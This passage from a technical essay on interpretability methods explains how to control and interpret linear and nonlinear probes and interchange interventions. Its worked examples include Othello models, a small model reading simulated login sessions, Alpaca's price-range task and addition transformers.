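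A more flexible probe may solve the problem. It makes sense to start with small additions, such as squares and products of the main activation directions, before trying a hidden layer. But a powerful enough probe could work out the Othello board by itself from any activations that preserve the list of moves.

One check is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues got 25.4% of squares wrong on an untrained network and 1.7% wrong on the trained one, so most of their success came from what the network had learned. Another check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. For a probe that labels words, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the network shouldn't represent them, and the probe can only succeed by memorising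 them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a nonlinear probe finds a variable that a linear one missed, but has almost no selectivity, we have learned little about the network.

### What to compare a score with

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each activation has the label of some other input. This keeps the labels' overall distribution but breaks their connection to the activations. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much scores vary by chance. If the score on the true labels falls within that range, it is no evidence that the activations encode the variable. Shai and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times for Mess3, and Balcells and colleagues found that shuffled labels gave $R^2$ values far below those for the true labels.

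An untrained network provides a more demanding comparison, since linear probes can succeed even on random weights. But researchers need to set up this control as carefully as the main experiment. Kutluozen and colleagues trained linear probes to find the positions of people and animals in simple drawings from an image model's activations. The trained model gave an $R^2$ of 0.88 and an untrained one 0.33. Their probe included a fixed penalty on large weights, which lowered the untrained model's score because its activations varied less. When they tuned the penalty, that score doubled to 0.66. A fixed penalty could also lower a probe's score on a trained network if the variable we want takes up only a small share of the activity.

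When the Othello studies ran this control, Li and colleagues found that linear probes on an untrained network were right about 71–73% of the time, but Nanda and colleagues found only 34–37%. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time, so Nanda and colleagues' figures probably understate what a well-fitted probe could achieve.

A third comparison leaves out the network altogether. Garg calls the best score from simple features of the input the floor, and the best possible score from the full input the ceiling. He then measures how far the probe gets from one to the other:

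$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello, the baseline predicted each disc's colour from a record of who placed it, ignoring all later changes of colour. This baseline reached 80% accuracy and the linear colour probe reached 74%, so the probe recovered −30% of the available range above the baseline. The "mine" and "yours" probe recovered 92% of that range.

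Sometimes a simple baseline scores so high that a probe has almost no room to improve on it. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 94–98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, and Garg got 92–98% just by counting short word sequences in them. A probe could not clearly beat that baseline even if the network held a perfect profile of the user, so failing to beat it doesn't show that the profile is missing.

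The solution is to find data on which the explanations make different predictions. In one of the cases Garg examined, a classifier that used only the wording of sentences learned to recognise true comparisons between numbers. On statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is about chance, while probes trained on the same comparisons using a language model's activations reached 97%. The wording no longer revealed which statements were true, so a failure by the probes would have been informative.

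A badly chosen control can make a probe fail. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in the language model Qwen3-14B. They used 250 problems of each type, with each type taken from a different benchmark. A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that a regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Because each type had its own benchmark, this also removed everything the regression could predict from the reasoning type. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the problems.

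The perfect score was poor evidence, since the probe could have recognised the benchmarks. But the fall to chance was unavoidable, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning were the same label in this experiment and removing one also removed the other. The average activation was then practically the same for all three types, so a linear probe could not tell them apart. This would have happened even if the model represented the types of reasoning perfectly.

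Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed real signal. When they instead kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe was still nearly perfect, though the problems still differed in subject and vocabulary. As they recommend, a fair test would need all three types of problem in the same format and with similar wording.

### Could the probe have found the variable?

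None of these comparisons shows that a probe would have found the variable if it had been there. To test that, we need a positive control, a network that must hold the fine variable. In the coin example, we could train a second recurrent network of the same design on the same flips, but give it the threshold only after the tenth flip. It would then report whether the number of heads reached that threshold, which might be three or seven. Any two head counts give different answers for some threshold, so the network has to distinguish all eleven counts until it reads the threshold. If our probe can't find the count in this network, our method is at fault.

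Training the second network to output the count itself would be simpler, but it would be an easier test for the probe. The final layer would have to arrange the counts so that a simple output step could tell them apart, and a linear probe would then succeed almost automatically. If the probe passes the harder control, it can find the count in at least one network whose task requires it, but the original network could still store the count in some other form.

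Researchers can also plant a variable in more realistic data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text whose content depended on a hidden variable with eight states. Because the researchers had planted the variable, they could calculate the ideal belief state at every token. A linear regression fitted on 4,000 documents recovered a noisy version of this belief state from 1,000 others. On a comparison model, the regression had a low $R^2$ for the belief state but still identified the variable's current state more often than chance. A positive control should therefore test for the same quantity as the main probe, since a related quantity may be much easier to recover.

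The amount of data matters in two ways. First, the test set must be large enough to distinguish a weak signal from luck. Suppose that guessing is right with probability $p_0$ and the probe with probability $p_1$. If we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent test cases we need is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

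If a probe gets a yes-or-no variable right 55% of the time, it takes about 620 test cases to distinguish that from chance. At 52%, it takes about 3,900. Tokens from the same text usually count as less than one case each, because their activations are correlated.

Second, the probe needs enough training data. Language models often have thousands of activations per token, and a linear probe has to estimate a weight for each. Suppose the best possible linear probe on 4,096 activations would reach an $R^2$ of 0.3. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, ordinary least squares with 10,000 training examples would give an $R^2$ of about −0.19 on new data, which is worse than always predicting the average. With 100,000 examples it would give about 0.27. A researcher with the smaller dataset would see the probe fail completely, even though the activations partly predict the variable.

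A penalty on large weights reduces this problem, and a probe needs far less data when the signal is strong. Balcells and colleagues got high scores with only 1,000 training tokens from a model with 4,096 activations per token, but the Othello probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training samples to converge. Plotting the held-out score against the amount of training data helps show whether a probe had enough. If the score is still rising at the end, the probe needs more data.

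### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check the data first, since comparing the floor with the ceiling requires no access to the network. The positive control comes next, because a failure on the original network means little until the method has worked somewhere. Searching through labels, layers and kinds of probe is worthwhile only after that, and every stage of the search should include shuffled labels and an untrained network as controls.

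| Step | Result | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the floor with the ceiling | They are almost equal | Nothing about the network; we need different data |
| 2. Probe a network that must hold the variable | The probe fails | The method is at fault, or there is too little data |
| 3. Try other labels, layers and positions with a linear probe | One combination clearly beats the controls | The variable is readable there, in that form |
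| 4. Join layers, then try nonlinear probes | One beats the same probe on an untrained network and has good selectivity | The variable is present in a form that the first probe could not read |
| 5. Review the failures | Nothing beats the controls | These probes cannot read the variable, down to the weakest signal they could have detected |

Searching over many probes can also produce false positives. Eight layers, ten positions and five sets of labels make 400 probes, and about 20 of them would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate even if the variable were absent. So we should choose the best combination on one set of data and report its score on a separate set.

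A complete failure at step 5 still doesn't show that the variable is absent, because the network could represent it in a form that nobody tried. In many cases, the score will be clearly better than the controls but far below the positive control, whichever labels, layers and probes we use. If the score is also close to the coarse ceiling, a coarser variable becomes a serious possibility, and we can test for it directly.

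## Testing for a coarser variable with probes

A weak probe or a noisy version of the fine variable could also produce a score close to the coarse ceiling. To tell these apart from a coarser variable, we list the coarse variables the network might hold, work out which mistakes each would cause, and compare them with the mistakes the original probe makes. Then we train new probes to look for finer distinctions among the values that each coarse variable groups together.

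### Listing the candidates

The minimal variable for the task is the obvious first candidate. We should add the variables that other plausible mechanisms would use, and any simple feature of the input that is related to the fine variable. For the network that reads ten coin flips, the list after nine flips might look like this:

| What the network holds | Best score for the exact count | Probe's answer for 2 heads | Probe's answer for 6 heads |
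|---|---|---|---|
| The exact count | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| A count that stops at five | 74.6% | 2 | 5 |
| Only the required cells (0–3, 4, 5–9) | 65.6% | 3 | 5 |
| Only whether the count is odd or even | 49.2% | 4 | 4 |

Li and colleagues made similar predictions for their transformers that track rearranged objects. They worked out how two linear probes should behave at each layer under each of four possible algorithms. One probe predicted the full arrangement, and the other predicted only whether it was an even or odd number of swaps from the start. If a model tracked the objects one move at a time, the share of arrangements the first probe got right would rise steadily with depth. If it combined neighbouring moves, that share would roughly double with each layer. If it also worked out "even or odd" separately, the second probe would be perfect from an early layer, while the first was still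 poor. Each trained model matched one of the last two patterns. Li and colleagues warn that a match is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given algorithm.

Their results also show that a linear probe can miss a coarse variable even when a linear probe can read the fine one. In some models, linear probes could not read whether the arrangement was even or odd at any layer, although they could read the full arrangement, which determines it, in the later layers. A linear probe for a coarse label has to separate two groups of values with a single boundary, which may be impossible if the groups are interleaved. So if a coarse probe fails, it makes sense to add up the fine probe's probabilities within each cell.

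### Comparing the mistakes

A confusion matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each value the probe can predict. If the network holds only the coarse variable, the probe's answers can't depend on the fine value within a cell, so the rows for values in the same cell should match apart from chance. In the coin example after nine flips, the best probe would give 3 heads a probability of 65% and 2 heads a probability of 28% for every sequence with 0 to 3 heads. A noisy counter would instead confuse 3 heads with 4 about as easily as 2 with 3, even though 3 and 4 are in different cells.

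The probe's accuracy on the exact count should also match what the coarse variable predicts. The coarse ceiling of 65.6% assumes that the probe always identifies the right cell. If a coarse probe gets the cell right only 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the count, we should expect about 62% accuracy on the exact count.

Merging the values that a probe mixes up in its confusion matrix can never lower its score, because every right answer stays right and some wrong ones become right. A higher score after merging is therefore not by itself evidence of a coarse variable. Eleven head counts can be split into groups of neighbouring counts in 1,024 ways, and one of these will often fit the probe's mistakes well by luck.

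Medical researchers have made the same error with tumour markers, substances whose level may predict how a cancer will develop. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) criticised studies that tried every possible cutoff between "low" and "high" levels, kept the one that best separated the patients' outcomes, and then tested it on the same patients. He estimated this method's false-positive rate at around 40%, instead of the intended 5%.

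The mistakes can still suggest a grouping, but we need new data to test it, and we should report how many groupings we tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose their pilot tests, because otherwise they could explore widely and register only the version that worked.

### Looking inside a cell

A within-cell test trains a new probe to tell apart the fine values in one cell, using only cases from that cell and equal numbers of each value. A new probe is needed because the original one had to fit the large differences between cells and may have missed small differences within them.

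These small differences can survive even when the training task does not need them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object but merged the labels into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog". By the end of training, the last layer's activations had formed five tight clusters, one for each pair, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. If the activations had encoded only the pair, a probe for the original ten classes could have reached at most 50% accuracy. The researchers located the smaller clusters without using the original labels, trained a linear classifier on them, and got 93% accuracy on new images, nearly matching a network trained with all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

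Airplanes and dogs look very different, so it's perhaps unsurprising that their activations stayed apart, and we can't assume that the activations for 2 heads and 3 heads will too. The example does show that we should scale the activations using only cases from the cell, because a probe can easily read differences that look negligible next to the distances between clusters.

A within-cell test can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a transformer has read all ten flips, and we train a probe to distinguish 3 heads from 4. The activations at the last token usually encode that token, so the probe can read the last flip, which is heads in 30% of sequences with 3 heads and 40% of those with 4. If the two counts are equally common in the test set, a probe that predicts 4 after heads and 3 after tails will be right 55% of the time, even if the network doesn't count heads. We could avoid this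 by choosing sequences so that the last flip is heads equally often for both counts.

### Conditional probing and usable information

When there are too many such cues to balance by hand, we can measure what the activations add to them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the activations $h$. They then subtract one score from the other:

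$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

The zeros take the place of the activations, so that both probes have the same number of inputs.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to parts of speech in the language model RoBERTa. A word alone often reveals whether it is a noun or a verb, so they used a representation of the word without its context as the baseline. When they compared a probe on the activations with one on this baseline, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network, and that the information that faded was mainly what the word alone already provided.

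We can test for a coarse variable by using the true cell as $B$. The second probe then only has to choose between the fine values in that cell, so this is equivalent to running a within-cell test in every cell and averaging the results, weighting each by how common the cell is. If we also include the last flip in $B$, reading it doesn't improve the probe's score.

This method estimates a quantity defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020). In Claude Shannon's theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about someone's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could recover the text from the message. Shannon's measure has the same drawback for transformers, because their activations almost surely determine the whole prompt and therefore every count, whether or not a probe can read it.

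Xu and colleagues count only the information that some chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, can extract. They first define the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after the best predictor in the family has seen $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gave to the value that turned out to be true. The V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

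$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues added a version for what $h$ contributes beyond a baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

In the coin example, if the network holds only the final answer, a linear probe can extract 0.96 of the count's 2.71 bits, but the activations add nothing once we supply the answer as $B$. If the network holds the exact count in a linearly readable form, the activations add the remaining 1.75 bits beyond $B$. A real network could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.75 bits, so this measurement is more informative than a verdict of "fine" or "coarse".

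The result always depends on the family of probes, and larger families need more data. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose that a within-cell test has 1,000 balanced cases and the probe gets 508 of them right. The score of 50.8% is close to guessing, but it has some uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% interval around an accuracy $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ independent cases:

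$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$$

This gives 47.7% to 53.9%, which rules out a strong signal that this probe could read, but not a weak one. An accuracy of 53.9% could mean that every case contains a weak signal, or that the probe reads the value perfectly in 8% of cases and guesses in the rest. The second possibility would matter a lot if those cases had something in common.

Cases from the same text or session aren't independent, and Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error on a real benchmark. If ours tripled too, our interval would run from 41.5% to 60.1%, which would rule out very little.

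Before claiming that a signal is too weak to matter, we have to decide how strong it would need to be. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends setting limits in advance for what counts as negligible, then checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside them. In our example that interval is 48.2% to 53.4%. If we had decided to ignore anything within five points of chance, we could call the result practically equivalent to guessing. With limits of two points, it would be inconclusive.

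The assumed chance level can be wrong. Sion tested a probe on pairs of environments with different right answers, and first planned to count a pair only if the probe got both members right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two members, with no information about which answer is right, gets both right half the time. Simulations revealed the problem before Sion collected the data, so the final test compared the probe's accuracy on single environments with a chance level of 50%.

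### A language model that reads login sessions

An experiment from August 2026 applied several of these checks to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions in which an AI agent used a computer system. The agent could always read files but could write only after logging in. Three failed login attempts permanently locked the account, and logging out reset the failure count to zero.

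A session could be in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failed logins, or "rule broken", which was permanent. These are the states of the smallest automaton for the rules, so for any two of them, some next action has different consequences. For example, another login attempt is allowed after two failures but breaks the rules if the account is locked. The current state never appeared in the transcript, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so the only way to know that the account was locked was to count the failures.

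The model read the sessions but took no actions. A linear probe predicted the state from the model's activations at each event, using separate sessions for training and testing. The analysis relied on layer 18, although probes on earlier layers scored higher, because a random-label control suggested that those earlier probes were partly memorising the wording.

| Test | Probe's accuracy | Comparison |
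|---|---|---|
| All events, six states | 88.6% | 76.9% from the transcript's text alone; 20% for always naming the commonest state |
| Events where the state depends on the order of what came before | 80.8% | At most 60.4% for any method that ignores order |
| "Two failures" or "locked", in order-dependent cases | 50.8% | 50% for guessing |
| The same, with the rules stated in the prompt | 56% | 50% for guessing |

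The second row is good evidence that the activations reflect the order of events as well as which events occurred. The third row is a within-cell test of the suspected cell, which contains "two failures" and "locked". Probes did not do meaningfully better than chance on this test at any layer, whereas the original probe identified states such as "logged in" and "zero failures" 96% of the time.

The 56% in the last row is harder to dismiss as guessing, which would give about 50%. Its interval would be 52.9% to 59.1% with 1,000 independent cases and 49.1% to 62.9% with 200, so only the larger sample would rule out guessing.

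The mistakes also changed with time. Immediately after a failed attempt, the probe classified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four filler turns, in which nothing relevant happened, and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe predicted "locked" instead. Accuracy for "locked" rose from 59% right after the attempt to as much as 96% later. The author interprets this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked as the session goes on.

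The drift may instead come from the probe's training data. A locked account stays locked, while a session with two failures leaves that state at the next login attempt, so long stretches of filler after a failure may have been more common in locked sessions. A probe that could read the number of filler turns but not the number of failures would then learn to predict "locked" after a long stretch. Balancing the two states at each number of filler turns would show which explanation is right.

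### What the split-half check can show

When the probe confuses two states, the model may hold a definite but wrong count, which the probe reads correctly, or it may hold no count for the probe to read. To distinguish these cases, the author trained two more probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compared their answers on events the original probe had got wrong. If the activations clearly indicated a wrong state, both probes should have found it. They agreed on only 34% of these errors, and on no more than 62% for any pair of states the original probe had confused. The author concluded that the model stores no count at all.

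The low agreement is evidence against a definite wrong count that a linear probe can easily read. It is weaker evidence that there is no count, because the check would almost never detect a very faint signal. If two probes are each right 55% of the time on two-way choices and their errors are independent, they agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The 34% figure also needs a baseline. Two probes that guess at random between two states agree at least half the time, so these probes must have spread their answers over more states, or the figure must count only some kinds of agreement.

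*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement between estimates of a variable's direction does not mean the variable is absent from the activations. The researchers looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates pleased messages from annoyed ones. They repeatedly split the message topics into two halves, estimated a direction from each half, and measured how well the two lined up, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For Yoruba messages, one model's agreement was only 0.101, yet a linear probe at the same layer still identified the sentiment 62.5% of the time, which was above chance.

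The halves disagree partly because each has less data than the full set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the standard correction for correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns an agreement of $r$ between halves into an estimate of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full data. For Said and colleagues' example, the formula gives only 0.18, so the direction would still look unreliable.

High agreement can also be misleading. In another model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the two halves agreed at 0.943, but the direction mostly reflected sentence length.

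The count could also be present in a nonlinear form. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a small nonlinear probe to recover a model's answer from its activations in five of ten cases where linear methods had failed. But in *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which covers speech models, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones at any of the 19 layers checked. A nonlinear within-cell test on the login sessions, with a random-label control, would take little compute.

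In the order-dependent cases, the total number of failures does not determine the state, because a logout resets the count. A model that kept a running total without resetting it would do badly on these cases, even though it was counting. The results straight after a failed attempt are consistent with this. The probe recognised 82% of the "two failures" cases there, and gave some other answer for only 41% of the "locked" ones, so it had some information about the difference. That information might be a running total, or a cue such as session length, since a third failure tends to come later than a second.

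Finally, the experiment covered one small model and one set of rules. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on a counting task. Linear probes recovered the running count in all six models at every depth tested, although accuracy at the last layer fell as the count rose. The login result may therefore be due to the model's small size, or to the count having to reset.

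### Coarser than the task allows

The coin network can merge 0 to 4 heads after the last flip without making any mistakes. A network that merged 4 heads with 5 would have to give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong on at least 20.5% of sequences. A probe for the exact count would fail on both networks because each would hold a coarser variable, but only the first network's variable is sufficient for its task.

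A model that merges "two failures" with "locked" would be like the second network. An agent that relied on it would sometimes try to log in to a locked account, or give up with one attempt left. So even if its author is right about the missing count, the login experiment does not show a network that keeps only what it needs to follow the rules. But Qwen2.5's developers trained it to predict text, and the number of failed logins may rarely have affected what came next in that text. The merged state could therefore be detailed enough for the training task, even though it is too coarse for the login rules.

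We can check whether the variable is too coarse by observing the model's behavior. If the variable is only as coarse as the task allows, the model should still act correctly after every fine value in the cell. If it is too coarse, the model should make errors exactly where the merged values require different actions. The author planned a test of this kind, which would encourage the model to write to a file, but did not run it.

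Errors in behavior don't prove that the variable is too coarse either. *RepProbe* (2026) describes a video model that miscounted repeated actions and tended to give the same few numbers whatever the true count. A linear probe, trained on 1,000 labeled clips, predicted the count from the last layer's activations far more accurately than the model's own answers did. The model also computes its answer from those activations with a linear step, so the count was available in a form it could have used.

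## Testing by intervention which variable the network uses

A probe can only show what someone could read from a network's activations. To find out which variable a network uses, we have to change its activations and see what happens to the output. If we choose the changes carefully, we can also learn whether the output depends on a fine variable or only on a coarse version of it.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

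An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. We run the network on the source and record its activations at a chosen place, such as one layer at one token. Then we run it on the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.

To interpret the result, we need a hypothesis about which algorithm the network follows and where it stores the algorithm's variables. We then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the network gives the same output. Suppose we think the coin-flip network's state after nine flips holds the number of heads. The base has three heads in its first nine flips and a fourth on the last, so the answer is "no". The source has six heads in its first nine. If we put the source's state into the base run just before the last flip, the network should count the last flip as the seventh head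 and answer "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching outputs}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

IIA can be high even for activations that have no effect on the output. If we choose coin sequences at random and swap the states after nine flips, the right answer stays the same in 56% of cases. Swapping such activations would therefore give an IIA of 56%. It makes sense to report the swaps that should change the answer separately from the ones that shouldn't.

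### Swaps within and between cells

If the network's output depends only on a coarse variable, a swap between two inputs in the same cell should change nothing. A swap between cells should change the output whenever the rest of the input makes the difference matter. After nine flips, the coin task requires the cells 0–3, 4 and 5–9, which gives these predictions:

| Heads in base | Heads in source | Kind of swap | Last flip of base | Answer before and after |
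|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Within a cell | Heads | No, no |
| 6 | 8 | Within a cell | Tails | Yes, yes |
| 3 | 4 | Between cells | Heads | No, yes |
| 3 | 4 | Between cells | Tails | No, no |
| 4 | 5 | Between cells | Tails | No, yes |

The between-cell swap in the fourth row is uninformative because a count of three or four heads stays below five if the last flip is tails. We need to choose a last flip for which the two counts lead to different answers.

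The between-cell swaps are also a control for the within-cell ones. If the network doesn't use the activations at the place we chose, or keeps a second copy of the variable elsewhere, a within-cell swap will change nothing, regardless of which variable the network computes. We should trust this null result only if between-cell swaps at the same place change the answer.

Even then, the network may hold the exact count. Two and three heads after nine flips lead to the same answer, so a network that is always right will give that answer whether or not its state distinguishes them. The swap only shows that the final answer doesn't depend on the difference. We can make the test more sensitive by recording the network's probability for each answer. A network that compares a rough count with a threshold might give "no" a lower probability after three heads than after two, while one that uses only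 the cell would give it the same probability in both cases.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of coarse variables, in which merging several values of a variable into one is called a "value merge". Its example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would still have pecked after a within-cell swap from crimson to scarlet.

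Their account also covers a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. We can describe part of this network by a yes-or-no variable, whether the first number is at least as large as the second, but only if the output step still receives both numbers. A coarse variable may be enough to describe one part of a network because the details reach the output by another route. If we swapped the details on that route too, the output would change even though the coarse variable stayed the same.

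### Distributed alignment search

A layer's activations usually hold several variables at once, and a single variable may be spread over many units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. It has two hidden units:

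$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. We might guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. We can test this with a base of (0, 1) and a source of (1, 1). If the guess is right, copying $h_1$ from the source into the base should have the same effect as making both inputs 1, so the output should become "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the base, which add up to only 1.54, so the output stays "false".

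The hypothesis fails because the weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. If we rotate the activations back, copy only the first coordinate from the source, and rotate them forward, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". The network did store the first input separately, but along a direction that doesn't match any single unit.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training:

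1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network, and the number of directions $k$ that might hold the variable.
2. Start with a random rotation $R$ of the activations at that place. Its first $k$ rows, $R_k$, are the candidate directions.
3. Take a base with activations $h_b$ and a source with activations $h_s$. Replace the base's values along the candidate directions with the source's:

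$$h' = h_b + R_k^{\top} R_k (h_s - h_b)$$

4. Run the rest of the network on $h'$ and compare its output with the algorithm's.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights fixed. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

A coarse variable can have a perfect IIA even if the network hasn't merged the fine values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". Using DAS, they got an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second. However, the representation DAS found could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Replacing both identities with those from another input also replaces the relation between them, so a network that stored only the words would pass the test for the relation.

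Their other network took two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. DAS again gave 100%, for two variables that record whether each pair is equal. This time the researchers could not split the representation of equality into representations of the separate objects. Evidence for a coarse variable is therefore much stronger if finer variables tested at the same place fail.

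### Price ranges in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Using a version of DAS that also learns the number of directions, the researchers compared four algorithms that would all do the task perfectly.

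| What the algorithm computes on the way | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The whole range | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The limit checks are coarse variables because each merges every combination of amount and limit that gives the same result. The other two algorithms keep track of actual prices. Swaps can distinguish these hypotheses because the algorithms often give different answers after the same swap. For example, suppose the base input has an amount of 5.00 dollars and a range of 2.00 to 7.00, so the answer is "yes". The table shows what each algorithm would answer after its variable is replaced with the value from one of two sources.

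| Source | Lower-limit check | Midpoint | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 dollars, range 6.50 to 9.50 | Yes | No | No |
| 1.00 dollar, range 3.00 to 8.00 | No | Yes | Yes |

The first source is a within-cell swap for the lower-limit check, because both amounts are above their own lower limits. Swapping the check's value should therefore not change the answer, even though the two ranges are very different. The second source is a between-cell swap, so swapping the check's value should change the answer, even though 5.00 dollars is within both ranges.

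The directions that Wu and colleagues found also worked in new settings. They trained an alignment for the lower-limit check on the range 5.49 to 8.49, and its IIA was just as high on 2.51 to 5.51. An alignment for both limits had an IIA of 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instructions, and again when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are above their baselines, but they are weak evidence that Alpaca also uses the midpoint or the range. The four algorithms predict the same output for many swaps, so a network that only checked the limits would sometimes match the midpoint and range algorithms too. These scores are also the highest from many layers and positions, and choosing the highest favours lucky results.

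The choice of positions leaves a larger gap. Wu and colleagues tested the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, in seven of the model's 32 layers. They also tested the token just before the amount as a control, expecting to find nothing there. They did not test the tokens that state the range, which come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could have computed the midpoint at those tokens, or stored both limits there for use at later tokens. A swap at a later token would leave that information in place.

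The study therefore supports the claim that Alpaca relies on limit checks once it has read the amount. It doesn't show that the model never represents the range, and some earlier tokens must carry information about the limits for the model to perform so well. We could test this by swapping the activations at all the tokens of the range together.

### Coarse in one component, fine in the whole

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. The models write the answer from left to right, which makes carrying difficult because the first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the last column, as in 555 + 448 = 1003.

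For each column, a model can sort the sum of the two digits into three classes. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of 9 does only when the column receives a carry from the one to its right. The researchers found attention heads whose outputs form three clusters, one for each class. Other heads compute the last digit of the sum (the sum modulo 10).

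Suppose that one component holds only the class and another holds only the last digit. Neither contains the full sum, but together they determine it:

| Digits | Full sum | Class | Last digit of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 8 or less | 3 |
| 4 + 5 | 9 | Exactly 9 | 9 |
| 6 + 7 | 13 | 10 or more | 3 |

The full sum is the last digit, plus 10 if the class is "10 or more". With all 100 pairs of digits equally common, the coarse ceiling for the full sum is 28% from the class alone and 75% from the last digit alone, but a probe that reads both could reach 100%. The components that compute the class and the last digit may also work at different tokens. In one six-digit model, most of the heads that compute the class do so near the end of the question, while the heads that compute the last digit work as the model writes the answer. A researcher who probed only one of these places could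 easily conclude that the whole network holds only a coarse variable.

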